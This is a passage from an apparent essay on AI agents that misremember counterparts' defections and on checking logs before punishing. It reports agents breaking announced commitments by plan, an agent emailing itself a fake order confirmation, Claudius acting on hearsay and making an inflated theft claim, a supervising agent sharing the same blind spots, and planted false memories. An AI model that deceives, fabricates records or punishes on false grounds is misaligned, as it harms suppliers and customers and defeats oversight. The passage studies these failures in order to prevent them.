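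Models vary widely in how they treat missing entries. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) notes that related research has mostly treated a gap in the evidence as a reason to hedge, without asking when the gap justifies a "no". In *ClosureBench*, Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026) gave six models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta the same facts under three rules, which counted a missing fact as unknown, as false, or as false only if it belonged to a category that the prompt listed as complete. In scenarios where the rule changed the answer, Llama 4 Scout got all three versions right 18% of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick did so 99% of the time.

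When the models had to approve, deny or ask for information, five of the six asked for information in 21% to 46% of the cases where the missing entry already justified a denial. This does little harm to an honest supplier, which at worst gets an unnecessary email. Mistral Small also made the more dangerous error of failing to answer "unknown" when the missing fact lay outside the complete categories. It answered correctly in only 31% of those cases. Four of the models never made this error, but a developer who doesn't want to rely on that can have code attach the label.

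### The supplier dispute, replayed

The second step would have stopped Claude 3.5 Haiku's dispute with Adrian Everett. To email Everett an accusation of theft, Haiku would have had to cite its payment of $272.50 and the inventory check that found nothing. Code would have compared the dates, found an arrival entry dated after the check, and blocked the email.

If the arrival entry had also been missing, the code would have had a payment, an expected delivery date and an old inventory check, which it would have labelled out of date. The third step would have triggered a new count that found the goods in storage, and Haiku could have stocked its machine that day.

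If the storage had really been empty, Haiku would have had to ask Everett what had happened, and both sides could have discussed the same entries in a shared log. If Everett had actually kept the money, the cap would have limited the claim to $272.50, about $30,650 less than Haiku demanded.

The steps would have stopped Claudius even sooner, since it had no message from Sarah to cite.

### What a check is worth

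How far should an agent trust its memory of a defection? That depends on how often the counterpart defects. Let *d* be the share of rounds in which it does. As before, let *a* be the chance of remembering cooperation as defection, and *f* the chance of remembering defection as cooperation. The share of remembered defections that really happened is

*d*(1 − *f*) / (*d*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *d*)*a*)

An agent whose memory is excellent by most standards can still be wrong about most of the defections it remembers if its counterpart rarely defects. Suppose an agent remembers 98% of real defections and falsely remembers one after 1% of cooperative rounds. If its counterpart defects in 2% of 10,000 rounds, the agent remembers 196 of the 200 real defections, plus 98 false ones from the 9,800 cooperative rounds, so 67% of the defections it remembers are real. If the counterpart defects in only 0.5% of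 rounds, the agent remembers 49 real defections and about 100 false ones, so only 33% are real.

A check that removes 95% of the false defections and none of the real ones would leave about 5 false ones and 196 real ones in the first case, so 98% of the remaining defections would be real. The table also includes a counterpart that cheats often.

| Counterpart defects in | Real, without a check | Real, with the check | Checks per false grievance removed |
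|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of rounds | 96% | 99.8% | 27 |
| 2% of rounds | 67% | 98% | 3.2 |
| 0.5% of rounds | 33% | 91% | 1.6 |

Checks are therefore most useful with the counterparts that an agent has least reason to suspect. They also add little work, because the agent runs one only when it is about to punish somebody, which happens in fewer than 3% of rounds in the middle row. To get the same improvement from memory alone, a developer would have to cut the rate of false recall from 1% to 0.05%.

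A real check would also clear some guilty counterparts. If it wrongly dismissed one real defection in ten, the share of real ones in the middle row would fall only from 97.6% to 97.3%. But the agent would act on only 176 of the 200 defections, so wrongful dismissals should be measured separately.

The 95% figure is an assumption, and it holds only if the check can catch errors in the agent's memory. An agent that rereads the faulty summary its memory came from will confirm every false grievance in it.

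### What tests of checking have found

Nobody appears to have measured how many false accusations a memory check prevents. Researchers have tested the parts, mostly with questions about long conversations.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, kept an unalterable log of each conversation alongside summaries that pointed back to the relevant pages. A small model, the router, looked at the summaries for each question and decided whether they were enough or whether the system should open the log. These are the results on 1,540 questions:

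| What the system read | Correct answers | Input tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 1.2 |
| Summaries, and the log when the router asked for it | 85.1% | 3,980 | 6.8 |
| The log every time | 87.3% | 7,398 | 17.2 |

Zhu and colleagues report a 54% saving in input tokens, but that figure leaves out the tokens the router itself reads. The saving is 46% when those are included, as they are in the table. The pointers also raised accuracy on questions that went to the log, from 77.5% to 81.7%.

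The router identified only 72% of the questions that needed the log. That rate is tolerable for small talk but too low for cancelling a contract, and 17 seconds is a short wait before an accusation. An agent should check the log before any punishment and let the router decide when to check it in all other cases.

A system can also check notes when the agent writes them. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Summarization*, matched each note to the line of dialogue it came from and had a small language model judge whether the line supported it. If it didn't, the system split the note into single facts, then corrected or deleted the unsupported ones. It flagged 8.4% of notes written by GPT-4o mini and 15.8% of those by the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. With the check, 17.4% of answers to later questions were wrong, compared with 21.4% without it. Missing answers rose from 18.3% to 19.1%,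 which suggests the check also deleted a few true details. The whole system used 11,590 tokens per session, about 16% more than Mem0, a popular memory system without such a check.

Yang and colleagues used HaluMem, a test on which Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that even the best memory system missed 37% of updates. The best systems now do better. *MemReader* (2026) reports a model with 4 billion parameters that made 94.6% of updates correctly and missed 5.1%. *TRUSTMEM* (2026), which verifies each change to the memory, scored 69 on a combined measure of completeness and accuracy, 12 points above the best rival in its own comparison but well below MemReader's 98. Better notes did not automatically produce better answers, as the older system MemOS still gave the fewest wrong answers in MemReader's comparison.

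### Project Vend, phase two

The closest thing to a field trial is the second phase of Project Vend. Anthropic gave Claudius a customer-relationship system, a database for tracking customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, and a new tool let it set reminders. Anthropic also instructed it to look up the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Anthropic counts forcing Claudius to follow procedures among its most effective changes, and describes procedures as a kind of institutional memory.

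The business did much better. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the shop expanded to New York and London. But Anthropic also replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and improved the prompts, while the staff grew tired of haggling. Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up throughout and does not clearly separate the phases, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the records. Profit is also an indirect measure of fairness to suppliers, and Anthropic gives no count of false accusations for either phase.

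A second agent can fail as a check on the first. Anthropic appointed an agent named Seymour Cash as chief executive and required it to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and refunds tripled. Anthropic notes that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which is to be expected because both agents ran on the same model. For the same reason, a second copy of a model is a poor judge of the first copy's memories.

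Claudius also acted on hearsay, even though it had records. When an employee claimed to have seen several people take items without paying, Claudius asked what they had taken so that it could message them and demand payment, though it didn't know who they were. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. Under the six steps, it would first have compared the stock with the sales, which would have shown whether anything was missing, though not who took it.

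### When the log is at fault

A log can be wrong, for example when a driver scans a parcel as delivered but leaves it next door. Recording the source of each entry helps, because "the courier reports delivery" and "the storeroom scanner registered 40 kg" are different claims, and the code can require both before it closes an order. Recording sources would also have exposed the agent in Andon Labs' trials that emailed itself a fake order confirmation, since the log would have listed the agent as both sender and recipient.

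A log can also be incomplete. If the roaster agrees to a later date by phone, the log won't show the change, and the agent may treat the old date as binding. The parties can agree that a change counts only once both have confirmed it in the log. Without such an agreement, the agent shouldn't treat a missing entry as proof that there was no call.

Someone may tamper with the records. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (2026) reports that planted falsehoods can stay in an agent's memory for months. It also reports a proposal from the security firm Forcepoint to store every memory with its source and hold contradictory memories until a user has reviewed them. A shared log makes tampering harder because the counterpart has a copy, but it doesn't protect against a false statement that was already in the first email.

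Finally, an agent can retrieve the right entry and still get the answer wrong. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests whether memories make agents too agreeable, 61% to 62% of the errors across three memory systems came after the system had found the relevant memory, so a better search wouldn't have prevented them. This is why the second step should go to code, which can check whether the delivery date was before the due date by comparing two numbers, without a model's judgment.

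### When the counterpart really did cheat

Checks before punishment would not be worthwhile if they mostly gave cheats more time, and agents do break their word. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced to the others what it would do, and then acted. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, all since replaced.

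How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game. In groups of identical models, the lowest and highest rates were:

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

Most of these breaches were planned. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, over 90% of the breaches were already in the model's private plan. GPT-5.2 was an exception in a game where one player must make a sacrifice or everybody loses. Only 4.5% of its breaches there were in the plan, and the rest were apparently decided later. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision, and that nobody should cite their rates as estimates for deployed systems.

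With the recall rates used above, an agent that remembers a breach by a counterpart that breaks 62% of its announcements will be right more than 99% of the time. Checking the log then adds little, but it also takes little effort. An agent can't know the rate in advance, because the same model may be honest in one game and not in another, so it is better to have code count the kept and broken promises in the log. If the log also recorded which supplier each batch came from, the count would help with the opposite failure, common in E-Commerce Bench, of buying again from suppliers who had already cheated.

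An agent can break its announcement in a way that benefits the group. In one game, diners split a bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal at the others' expense. Llama 4 Maverick broke its announcements in 98.4% of cases by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. Group members earned an average of 2.99 points each, compared with the 2 points they would each have earned if everyone had ordered the expensive meal. Code that checks for defection should therefore test whether a broken announcement harmed anyone, because comparing only words and actions would label these agents as repeat defectors.

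Llama fared much worse in mixed groups. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced that they would do so, but the others then ordered the expensive one. Llama averaged 0.02 points a round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. All the agents saw every announcement, action and score after each round, so Llama had an accurate record of the others' behavior, yet the gap lasted all ten rounds. For an agent like that, the software should block unjustified punishment and also stop the next deposit once code has confirmed a real breach.
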